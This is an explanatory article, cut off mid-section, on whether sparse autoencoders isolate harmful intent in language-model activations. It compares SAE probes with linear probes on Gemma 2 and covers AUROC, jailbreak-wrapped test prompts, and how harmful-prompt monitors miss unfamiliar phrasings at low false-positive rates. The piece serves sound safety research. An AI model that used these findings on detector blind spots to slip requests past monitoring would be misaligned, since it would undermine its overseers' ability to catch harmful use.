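# Whether sparse autoencoders isolate concepts such as harmful intent

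## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and what isolating a concept means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a combination of many separate units. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept a person can understand. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful intent, meaning that a prompt asks for something harmful. They reported that a simple classifier trained on labelled examples detected harmful intent almost perfectly in the model's activity, while small sets of SAE units did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Why might an SAE have no unit for a concept that a classifier can detect in the same activity?

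### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically a list of thousands of numbers. Most SAEs and detectors of the kind discussed here take their activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

Individual neurons in a language model seldom have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions because each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and these directions overlap a little.

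*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks trained to compress five properties of the input into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. An n-dimensional space has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number at almost right angles grows exponentially with n, so a vector of a few thousand numbers has room for a great many concepts.

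Storing more concepts than there are dimensions causes interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, with three concepts stored in two numbers. Each concept has a direction in a plane, and the directions are 120 degrees apart, so the overlap between any two is −1/2. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Setting the negative readings to zero then gives exactly the right answer. But if all three concepts are present with strength 1, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one in which no concept is present.

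Superposition works as long as few concepts are present at once, and a method for undoing it can use the same fact. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that if concepts are sparse, one may be able to recover them by finding a set of directions from which any given activation can be rebuilt using only a few.

### What an SAE is trained to do

Write **h** for an activation of d numbers. An SAE computes F new numbers from it, with F much larger than d, and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

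$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of z is a latent, one unit of the SAE. Each column of W_dec is the direction that its latent contributes to the rebuilt activation ĥ. The function σ sets most latents to zero on any one token. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following loss small on average, here in the common form that Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, write down:

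$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which penalizes using many of them, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

SAE designs differ mainly in the activation function σ. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty to limit the number of active latents. A TopK SAE fixes that number directly by keeping the k largest values on each token and zeroing the rest. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes values below a threshold learned separately for each latent, and its penalty depends on the number of active latents instead of the sum of their sizes. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token.

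Nothing in the loss mentions human concepts. It is worth working out what the loss does favour. Suppose that a concept, when present, adds an amount a to the activation along some direction that no other latent covers. A latent of size z for that direction contributes (a − z)² + λz to the loss. If a is greater than λ/2, the best choice is z = a − λ/2, and it lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² compared with leaving the concept out. (It also understates the concept by λ/2, a bias that helped to motivate later designs.) If the concept is present on a fraction p of tokens, the average saving is

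$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$$

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training tends to assign them to directions that are common and large. The formula doesn't include how much people care about a direction or how much it affects what the model writes. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so a latent for harmful intent starts at a disadvantage unless its direction is large. This calculation is simplified, since real latents overlap and compete, but an experiment by Braun and colleagues, recounted by Shi and colleagues, directly supports the general point. An SAE trained on reconstruction devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, even though disturbing that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output and the activations in later layers devoted two latents to it.

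### Where the hope came from

The idea that sparse units match human concepts is therefore an empirical hypothesis, and a recent one. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and studied one SAE with 4,096 latents in detail. They relied on an older conjecture that the hidden variables behind natural data are often sparse, and on the toy-model result that networks can store sparse variables in superposition.

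One latent was active on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. But in a random sample of text, the latent was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent, also specific to Arabic script, was active.

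This is about as favourable a case as one could pick, and Bricken and colleagues call their examples cherry-picked for ease of analysis. Researchers can use a list of characters to check whether a token is Arabic script, but they have no such list for checking whether a prompt has harmful intent. Bricken and colleagues also looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, found none that satisfied them, and relied instead on a mixture of signals that included reading examples and judging whether the latents made sense. They stayed agnostic about whether a model is really composed of such units or whether the units are a convenient description after the fact.

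In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. They found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active on both text and pictures of the bridge, and others related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. These results raised expectations for safety work considerably, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the training loss as "only a proxy" for interpretable units that explain behaviour, and warns against reading too much into the mere existence of safety-related latents.

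For each latent they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues tried to show that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active, and that changing the latent produces relevant behaviour. Neither claim implies that the latent is active whenever the concept is present. A monitor for harmful prompts depends on this, because it fails when it misses one.

There is also some doubt about what the units should match. Elhage and colleagues considered defining them as properties that people can understand, but did not want to exclude properties that people don't yet understand. They instead defined them as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. By that definition, an SAE could succeed completely and still have no latent for harmful intent, if the model has no unit for that concept and people assemble it from several others.

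### Detectors trained on labels

A linear probe, by contrast, starts with a named concept. Researchers collect prompts with and without the concept, run the model on them and record each activation h. A standard fitting method such as logistic regression then finds a weight vector w and a constant c such that the score w·h + c is high for prompts with the concept and low for those without it. People also call this a dense probe because w may use every coordinate of the activation.

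A linear probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can find only concepts that someone thought to label. An SAE is trained without labels, and people work out afterwards what each latent stands for, usually from the texts on which it is most active. This makes SAEs attractive for discovering concepts nobody had listed. A probe can also use anything that separates the two groups of labelled examples, including punctuation. Even when a probe has found the right property, it shows only that the property is readable. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties are linearly readable from networks with random weights, so a model does not necessarily use what a probe detects.

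To compare SAEs with linear probes on equal terms, researchers build a classifier on the SAE's latents. A k-sparse SAE probe uses only k of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) pass the activations of the training prompts through the SAE encoder and keep the k latents whose means differ most between prompts that have the concept and prompts that lack it. They then fit a logistic regression on those latents. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one latent. They use k = 16 for probes that a person can inspect and k = 128 for performance, with SAEs that have between 16,000 and a million latents.

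Like a linear probe, a k-sparse probe is trained on labels, which it uses both to choose its latents and to weight them. But it combines only a few latents, whereas a linear probe can use every dimension of the model's activations. Smith and colleagues expected this restriction to help because, if latents approximate the concepts the model uses, a few of them should capture what matters about harmful intent, while a dense probe can more easily pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts.

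A little algebra shows what the restriction costs. Let dᵢ be the direction of latent i, and let e = h − ĥ be the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The score of any linear probe is then

$$w \cdot h + c \;=\; (w \cdot b_{dec} + c) \;+\; \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot e$$

The SAE represents any direction the linear probe finds as a weighted sum over latents, apart from the last term. A linear probe can therefore detect a concept clearly in the activations even when a k-sparse probe misses it. The sum may have hundreds of small terms, of which the k-sparse probe keeps only k. The useful information may be in e, which the latents don't capture. Or different latents may contribute to the sum on different kinds of prompt, so the k latents chosen on one kind will miss the concept on another.

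Kantamneni and colleagues run such comparisons because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE against. Instead, they look for tasks on which a good SAE ought to help. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, warns that reconstruction quality may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

### Scoring a detector

The usual metric for a detector is AUROC, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, the harmful prompt scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

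AUROC requires no threshold, which is convenient for research but can mislead in practice, because a working monitor needs a threshold to decide whether to flag each prompt. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at a specific threshold. Researchers set the threshold so that a chosen share of harmless prompts is wrongly flagged, then report the share of harmful prompts that score above it. In the toy set, a threshold of 0.7 flags half of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, so the true-positive rate is 50% at a false-positive rate of zero.

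A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. If 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 980 score below every harmful prompt, the AUROC is 0.98. At 1% false positives, the monitor can flag at most ten harmless prompts, so its threshold must be above the scores of all the harmful ones, and it catches none of them. A 1% limit is not strict either, because a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag 10,000 of them.

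If an unfamiliar prompt format raises or lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, but a threshold set on the old prompts is now too low or too high. For example, adding 0.2 to all four toy scores leaves the AUROC at 0.75, but the threshold of 0.7 now flags a harmless prompt.

### Four senses of isolating a concept

"The SAE isolates harmful intent" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

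The strongest claim about detection is that a single latent is active on all kinds of harmful requests and on little else. Setting k = 1 tests this claim. The Arabic-script latent nearly meets the equivalent standard for Arabic script, but fails on the prefix. Training can also produce such gaps systematically, by dividing a concept among narrower latents (splitting) or by leaving a general latent inactive where a more specific one is active (absorption).

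A weaker claim is that a few latents together are enough to detect harmful intent. How many count as "a few" is a matter of judgement, and the claim gets weaker as the number grows. Five latents that a person can recognise as aspects of harmful intent would be a finding about the model. A hundred latents for weapons, drugs, insults and imperative sentences might detect harmful prompts just as well, but would show only that a detector can be built from the SAE's latents.

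Detection should also hold in contexts unlike the training examples, whether it uses one latent or many. Such out-of-distribution data includes requests from other sources and requests inside a jailbreak, a rewording or wrapping meant to make the model comply. A set of latents that separates bomb recipes from cake recipes may have captured the topic of bombs rather than harmful intent. Linear probes face the same test, and results on the training prompts alone cannot show whether either tool passes it.

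In the last sense, which concerns control, isolating a concept means having latents that change the related behaviour and nothing else when they are changed. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, split this requirement in two for jailbreak defences. A defence is effective if it prevents harmful output on both known and unseen attacks, and specific if it preserves the model's general usefulness. Neither control nor detection guarantees the other. Lin and colleagues give the example of a latent that, when raised, reliably makes a model go back over its reasoning. It might represent uncertainty, or it might simply make the word "Wait" more likely. Detection can also succeed without control, because a property can be readable even if the model never uses it.

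In published experiments, researchers test different members of this set but often use the same word for them. Comparisons of probes measure detection and, if the test prompts are unfamiliar enough, transfer. Steering experiments, which alter activations while the model runs, measure control. Google DeepMind compared how well one latent, a few latents and a linear probe detected harmful intent in familiar and unfamiliar prompts, but did not test whether changing the latents would change the model's behaviour.

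## Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published their comparison in March 2025, in a post of results they did not think suited a paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a great deal of effort into SAEs and wanted to know how well they worked. The team looked for a task that other people care about, that has an objective score, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. The team reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make possible something that is difficult without them.

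The team would have seen it as a good sign even if the SAEs only came close to the best existing method's score, provided that they did so in a substantially different way.

### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

The prediction rests on a distinction between noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern that holds in one sample of prompts but disappears in new prompts from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout the source but not elsewhere. For example, if every harmful prompt in a dataset is an instruction and some of the harmless ones are questions, a question mark is good evidence that a prompt in that dataset is harmless, but it is misleading for harmful questions from other sources. The true signal holds everywhere. With a few thousand training examples, noise is a minor problem, so performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts depends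 mostly on whether a method relies more on the signal or on the spurious correlations.

Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to favour the signal over accidental cues. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple logical expression built from a few basic concepts. Some, such as danger or violence, would be part of what makes a request harmful. Others, such as turns of phrase common among people trying to cause harm, would merely accompany it. If an SAE gives each of these concepts its own latent or small cluster of latents, a probe limited to a few latents should use those, while a linear probe can also use many weak accidental cues.

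The team expected no such advantage on familiar prompts, since the SAE had learned its latents without labels.

### The prompts

The test used Gemma 2 9B IT, an open-weight chat model from Google. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind had released earlier for Gemma 2 models. The team took activations from layer 20, where probing was most reliable.

Google DeepMind counted a prompt with harmful intent as harmful whether or not the model refused it. A successful jailbreak stops the model from refusing but leaves the request as harmful as before, so a detector that had only learned to recognise an upcoming refusal would miss the prompts that are most important for a monitor to catch.

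| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions and questions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), an over-refusal benchmark and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, mostly role-play | Two others |
| Harmless rewrites of the prompts | Count the words in the text; ignore one numbered item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
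| Number of examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The over-refusal benchmark contains toxic-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the team used the weaker ones for training to make generalizing to the out-of-distribution (OOD) set harder.

The harmless rewrites keep the text of the original prompt, which may be dangerous, but change what the user wants done with it. Someone who asks how many words there are in a request for bomb-making instructions is not asking how to make a bomb, but a detector of alarming vocabulary, or of the topic of bombs, would still flag the prompt. The jailbreaks surround a harmful request with text that makes it look like something else. To classify both kinds of prompt correctly, a probe has to distinguish what a prompt asks for from what it mentions, at least on these particular rewrites.

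Some of the labels are debatable. For example, a list of synonyms for the key words of a dangerous request might be useful to the person who wrote the request. But any labeling mistakes affect both kinds of probe.

### Turning many tokens into one score

Each token in a prompt has its own activation, so a probe needs a rule for producing one classification per prompt. Smith and colleagues tried taking each value's maximum over all tokens in the prompt, and reading only the marker that closes the user's turn. Taking the maximum generally worked slightly better. They suspect that the model gathers information about harmfulness at the closing marker, which would also explain why pooling over tokens helped them less than it helped Anthropic with a classifier for biology-related misuse.

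The DeepMind team tested k-sparse probes with values of k from 2 to 50 and chose the latents in two ways. First, they ranked latents by difference in means, as Kantamneni and colleagues had done. Second, they fitted a regression on all latents with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, adjusted the penalty until roughly k latents remained, and then refitted on those latents without the penalty. Both methods gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the sparse probes did badly just because the latents were poorly chosen.

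The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h. This has no practical use, since h is available anyway, but it tests whether the reconstruction preserves the information needed to detect harmful intent, whether or not that information is concentrated in a few latents.

### What the probes scored

The linear probe was almost perfect, including on jailbreaks and datasets it had never seen.

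| | Training | Held-out, same sources | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the linear probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss when a probe reads the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same loss after finetuning the SAE on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Single latents did much worse and failed to fit even the training set. No latent in these SAEs was active on the harmful training prompts and inactive on the harmless ones, so the SAEs did not isolate harmful intent in the strongest sense, and unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the failure. On the OOD set, however, the best single latent from the finetuned SAEs came close to the linear probe in some cases.

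With more latents, the sparse probes came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts, but the post gives two figures for how many they needed. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that k-sparse probes can fit the training set at a k of about 20. In their results section, they write that a k of 5 or more largely closes the gap to the linear probe, although a small gap generally remains. The two statements may reflect different standards for a good fit. The difference matters for whether the SAE isolates harmful intent, because a person could work out what each of five latents contributes but would find this much harder with 20.

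The k-sparse probes did clearly worse on the OOD set than on familiar prompts, while the linear probe did almost as well on both. The team had predicted the opposite. They were also surprised by how well the linear probe did in absolute terms, since harmful intent seems like a complicated concept to detect with a single weighted sum.

### Did the SAEs see the right data?

The SAEs may have performed poorly because they were not trained on conversations. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no model-written responses. Concepts that matter mainly in chat, which could well include harmful intent, might therefore have been too rare in the training data for the SAEs to learn latents for them.

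To address this worry, Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also finetuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped about equally, so they used the finetuned SAEs, which took less compute to train, for the rest of the work. Finetuning closed only about half the performance gap between the SAEs and the linear probe.

The team then tried several ways to improve the results of finetuning. In one, they first reset some of the latents to random values, in case the existing latents were "already taken" and could not adapt. In another, they added the probe's training prompts to the finetuning data, repeated various numbers of times. Neither made a statistically significant difference. The second result suggests that the rarity of harmful prompts was not the main obstacle, since showing the SAE more of them should then have helped. But the evidence is weak, because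 the team describes SAE training as noisy and suspects that their probing dataset was too small to reveal modest effects.

### What the reconstruction loses

In the table, a probe that reads the reconstruction is worse by at most 0.0024 on familiar prompts, but on OOD prompts it is worse by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with the finetuned one.

If these numbers are differences in AUROC, the study's main metric, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction has an OOD AUROC of about 0.951. It would therefore rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with about one pair in 1,000 for the linear probe on the original activations.

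Sparsity does not explain this loss, since a probe on the reconstruction can use every active latent at once. Some of the information that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in unfamiliar settings appears to be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The loss is barely noticeable on the training prompts because the reconstruction still contains enough other differences to separate the two groups. Someone who tested the SAE only on familiar prompts would have concluded that it preserved nearly all the relevant information.

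Finetuning recovered only about a fifth of this loss (0.009 out of 0.048), although it closed about half the gap for SAE probes. If both figures are reliable, chat data helped mostly by concentrating information the SAE already had into fewer latents, rather than by capturing information it had missed.

### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked for the latents that best separated the Alpaca prompts from the HarmBench prompts. One of the best seemed to be a latent for question marks. When they checked the data, they found that only Alpaca contained questions, because the harmful prompts were all instructions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and normalised the two datasets to remove them.

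A linear probe trained on the uncorrected data would presumably have used the same cues. Nobody would have noticed from its score, because its AUROC on held-out prompts from the same two datasets would have been excellent, and its weights are just a long list of unlabeled numbers. The team was not sure they would ever have found the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts by hand.

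So the linear probe's OOD score is partly due to the SAE. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the comparison slightly biased against SAEs. They also note that Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without an SAE, by running a linear probe over pretraining text and reading the highest-scoring passages. The SAE seems to have been a convenient way to inspect the data, but perhaps not a necessary one.

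This use of an SAE is also less demanding than monitoring. The question-mark latent only had to lead a person to look at the punctuation, so it could expose the flaw without being active on every question. The SAE can come from a different model than the one the probe will monitor, because the flaw is in the prompts and an SAE on any reasonable model could reveal it.

### How much a score of 0.999 can show

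The linear probe scored 0.999, so even a perfect sparse probe could have beaten it by only 0.001. This ceiling weakens the experiment as a test of the original prediction that sparse probes would hold up better when spurious correlations break down, because the linear probe barely suffered from such correlations here. The ceiling does not account for the sparse probes' own drop on the OOD set, however. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE probes often generalised worse than linear probes on other concepts.

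*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a later study of probes for harmful prompts, also warns that AUROC can obscure how a detector behaves at low false-positive rates. An AUROC of 0.999 does give some guarantee, though. Suppose that a monitor wrongly flags a share f of harmless prompts and misses a share m of harmful ones. Every missed harmful prompt scores below every wrongly flagged harmless one, so at least a share m·f of all pairs is in the wrong order:

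$$1 - \text{AUROC} \;\ge\; m f$$

With an AUROC of 0.999 and f = 0.01, m is at most 0.1, so the linear probe catches at least 90% of the harmful prompts in the OOD set at a false positive rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the probe could miss all of them and still satisfy the inequality. The probe on the SAE's reconstruction has an AUROC of about 0.951, so it could miss all of them even at a rate of 1%.

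This guarantee assumes that someone sets the threshold using the OOD prompts themselves. A working monitor has to use a threshold chosen beforehand, and it can then miss most of the harmful prompts in an unfamiliar dataset. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful prompts, using models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on familiar prompts. On HarmBench, which these probes had not seen, they recognised between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and the training set. On AdvBench they recognised between 0.4% and 43.4%.

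To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained more probes on AdvBench, HarmBench and similar datasets. They then had a language model replace the dangerous content of the harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When the researchers had the harmless prompts rephrased in a different style, the probes classified at least 83% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests in these datasets tend to be worded.

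Linear probes are nearly perfect in one study and nearly useless in another, on some of the same datasets, partly because the studies use different metrics. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them depends entirely on where the threshold lies. An unfamiliar style of prompt can leave that threshold too high without changing how the probe ranks prompts.

The training data probably matters more. Smith and colleagues normalised the formatting and trained on harmless prompts with dangerous wording, so shortcuts would have helped their probe much less. Wang and colleagues' probes may even have learned the reverse of the question-mark flaw, treating question marks as a sign of harm. One of their two training sets is called ForbiddenQuestions, and the HarmBench prompts that the probes failed on were all instructions, as the Google DeepMind team had noticed.

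The 0.999 therefore comes from a linear probe trained on carefully prepared data and tested on moderately different prompts. This result shows that Gemma 2's activations contain a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts despite those differences, which is all the comparison with SAEs requires. A linear probe trained on another collection of harmful prompts might not find that direction.

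### Was the comparison unfair to the SAE?

An obvious objection is that a probe on SAE latents could never have outperformed a linear probe on the activation itself. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain any information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less because the reconstruction is imperfect. On this view, a probe on latents can learn only some of the rules that a linear probe can learn.

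The claim about information is correct, but the claim about rules is not. A latent is zero below its threshold, so a probe that adds up several latents can apply rules that no linear probe on the activation can. The claim about rules would hold if the latents were plain weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Suppose an activation is a single number x, with values of 2 and −2 for two harmful prompts and 0.5 and −0.5 for two harmless ones. A linear probe can only give higher scores to higher values of x or to lower ones. Either way, it ranks one harmful prompt above both harmless ones and the other below them, so its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose an SAE has one latent that outputs x when x is above 1 and another that outputs −x when −x is above 1, and both output 0 otherwise. Their sum is 2 for each harmful prompt and 0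 for each harmless one, so a probe that adds them has an AUROC of 1.0.

The objection is stronger against a probe that uses only one latent. A threshold can make two different values equal but can't reverse their order, so a single latent, read at one token, ranks prompts just as a particular linear probe would, except for some extra ties. The SAE probe is therefore close to a handicapped linear probe when k is 1, but not when k is 5 or 20.

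There is even a theoretical case that linear probes should be the ones to fail. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a network can store concepts linearly without making them linearly readable, because superposition makes them overlap. They calculate that with a million concepts, 100 of them present at once, a non-linear method could recover them from an activation of about 920 numbers, whereas a linear method would need about 20,000. Activations in typical language models have a few thousand. But the calculation is about recovering every concept, and a single one may still be easy to read. Harmful intent in Gemma 2 seems to be such a concept, with an OOD AUROC of 0.999.

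Thresholds discard information. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested how much this matters by training probes on an SAE's values before and after the activation function, using activations from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they took the maximum over all tokens, the two kinds of probe performed about equally well. On film reviews, using only the last token, a probe on the values before the activation function was competitive with an ordinary linear probe. These tests suggest that the lost information is not the main reason SAE probes do worse.

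The objection also doesn't account for the team's prediction that a sparse probe would do better on unfamiliar prompts because it had less information. A detector that can see only whether a prompt asks for a weapon will do better on prompts with different punctuation than one that can also see the punctuation. Having less information is a reason to expect a worse fit on the training set, and single latents did fit it badly. But less information alone is no reason to expect probes with 20 latents to match the linear probe on familiar prompts and do worse on new ones.

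### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the result and guess that several are true at once. In hindsight, they are also less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment does not test how well SAEs decompose activations. The four explanations are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. The names used for them below are for convenience.

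Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may be a complex concept rather than a simple function of a few concepts in the model. A linear probe could still detect it by adding up many small contributions. Even an SAE whose latents matched the model's concepts exactly would then need many latents to detect it, so improving the SAE would not close the gap with the linear probe. The team suggests this could be a fundamental problem for SAEs, since people want to find concepts like harmful intent and a well-functioning SAE would not provide them. Or the problem could be the concept itself, which is fuzzy and depends on the labelers' values. The team notes that this second explanation is hard to reconcile with the linear probe's success, because a probe fitted to one group's idiosyncratic labels shouldn't transfer so well to other people's datasets. That is a reasonable point, but blatant requests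 for harm are probably common in all of these datasets, and people with quite different values would agree on those.

The complexity of harmful intent can't fully explain the result. If the SAE were otherwise perfect, its reconstruction would equal the original activation, and a linear probe would do equally well on both.

Harmful intent may be a simple function of a few basic concepts for which the SAE has learned unclean latents. A latent for violence, for example, might be inactive on some kinds of violence or active on sports reports. If this explanation is right, better training should help the same small number of latents detect harmful intent more accurately, and examining the latents closely should reveal specific gaps. The gain from finetuning on chat data fits it.

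The SAE may have no latents for some of the relevant directions, so that a probe has to approximate them with the latents it has. The missing information would then be in the reconstruction error, and a probe on the reconstruction would do worse even though it could use every latent. The OOD losses of 0.048 and 0.039 fit this explanation. Comparing probes also gives a rough way to tell missing directions from unclean latents. If the latents are messy but together cover everything, a probe limited to a few of them should fail while a probe on the full reconstruction succeeds. The test is only rough because a probe trained on the reconstruction may also learn different, less reliable cues.

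Experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true concepts, give some support to both explanations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on mixtures of known concepts and held back certain combinations for testing. A probe might be trained on examples that combine concept 1 with 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3 until the test. Held-out jailbreaks pose a similar challenge because they put familiar kinds of request into unfamiliar surroundings. When the researchers supplied the true directions and used a slower method that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%, even with 10,000 concepts. The same method brought no meaningful improvement over the SAE itself when it used the directions the SAE had learned, because many of those directions were substantially wrong and no method of combining them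 could compensate.

The problem would then lie in training and could in principle be fixed. But nobody has yet fixed it at a realistic scale. With 5,000 concepts, a classical algorithm for learning the directions also failed. On activations from a real model, Gemma 2 2B, this algorithm did beat the SAE on all eight text-classification datasets, with a mean accuracy of 95.8% against 94.6%. A linear probe reached 95.6%. All eight test sets resembled their training data, so these results don't show how well the methods work on unfamiliar prompts.

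The SAE may represent spurious cues as well as it represents the real ones, because it is trained to reconstruct activations, and these encode question marks as well as violence. Limiting a k-sparse probe to a few latents does not favor the relevant ones, since they are chosen by how well they separate the training prompts. If this is what went wrong, a person should be able to improve the probe by deleting latents whose descriptions are unrelated to harm. Smith and colleagues had in effect already done this when they cleaned the data, but the cleaning also improved the linear probe.

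Kantamneni and colleagues tried deleting latents on three other tasks where SAE probes had transferred badly. They started with eight latents and had one language model describe each latent and another rank the descriptions by relevance. They then removed the least relevant latents first. Cutting the eight latents to one raised the OOD AUROC by 0.024 on recognising the phrase "living room" in other languages and by 0.052 on a test of logical entailment. On the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, they concluded that the probe needed all eight.

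## The same comparison on other concepts and other models

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with other probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, and the SAE probes did worse on average. This suggests that SAEs do badly not only on fuzzy concepts like harmful intent but also on plainer ones, such as whether a text concerns Italy. For some of the concepts, though, they found a single latent that was almost enough for detection, which Google DeepMind did not find for harmful intent.

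### 113 tasks and a quiver of arrows

The tasks include classifying whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The prompts contain between 5 and 1,024 tokens, and the probes use only the activation at the last token. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope.

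Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of baseline on the activations: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression on a few principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With this many probes, it is easy to be misled. Someone who trained dozens of SAE probes and reported whichever had the best test score on each task would see SAEs win on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore designed a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", which imitates a person who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they

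1. train every baseline, choose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on the test data;
2. add the SAE probes to the collection, choose again on the validation data, and record the test AUROC of whichever probe wins this time;
3. subtract the first test score from the second.

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.91 on validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. A person with access to the SAE probe would choose it for its higher validation score and get a test score 0.01 lower than the baseline's. If the SAE probe had scored only 0.88 on validation, the person would keep the baseline and the difference would be zero, however well the SAE probe did on the test.

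With plenty of data and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Scores on the other 99 tasks did not change, so the SAE probes chosen on those 14 must have been worse on average than the baselines they replaced.

The procedure may be slightly biased against SAEs. The SAE probes used three widths and two values of k, and each additional probe is another chance for one to score well on the validation data by accident. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also compared test scores directly, and the SAE probes still scored lower. On Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different collection, SAE probes again did not significantly improve results, although they did well on a few tasks.

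### When the labelled data are poor

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage only when labelled data are scarce or unreliable, because a probe on 16 latents has very few weights to fit, while a linear probe has thousands.

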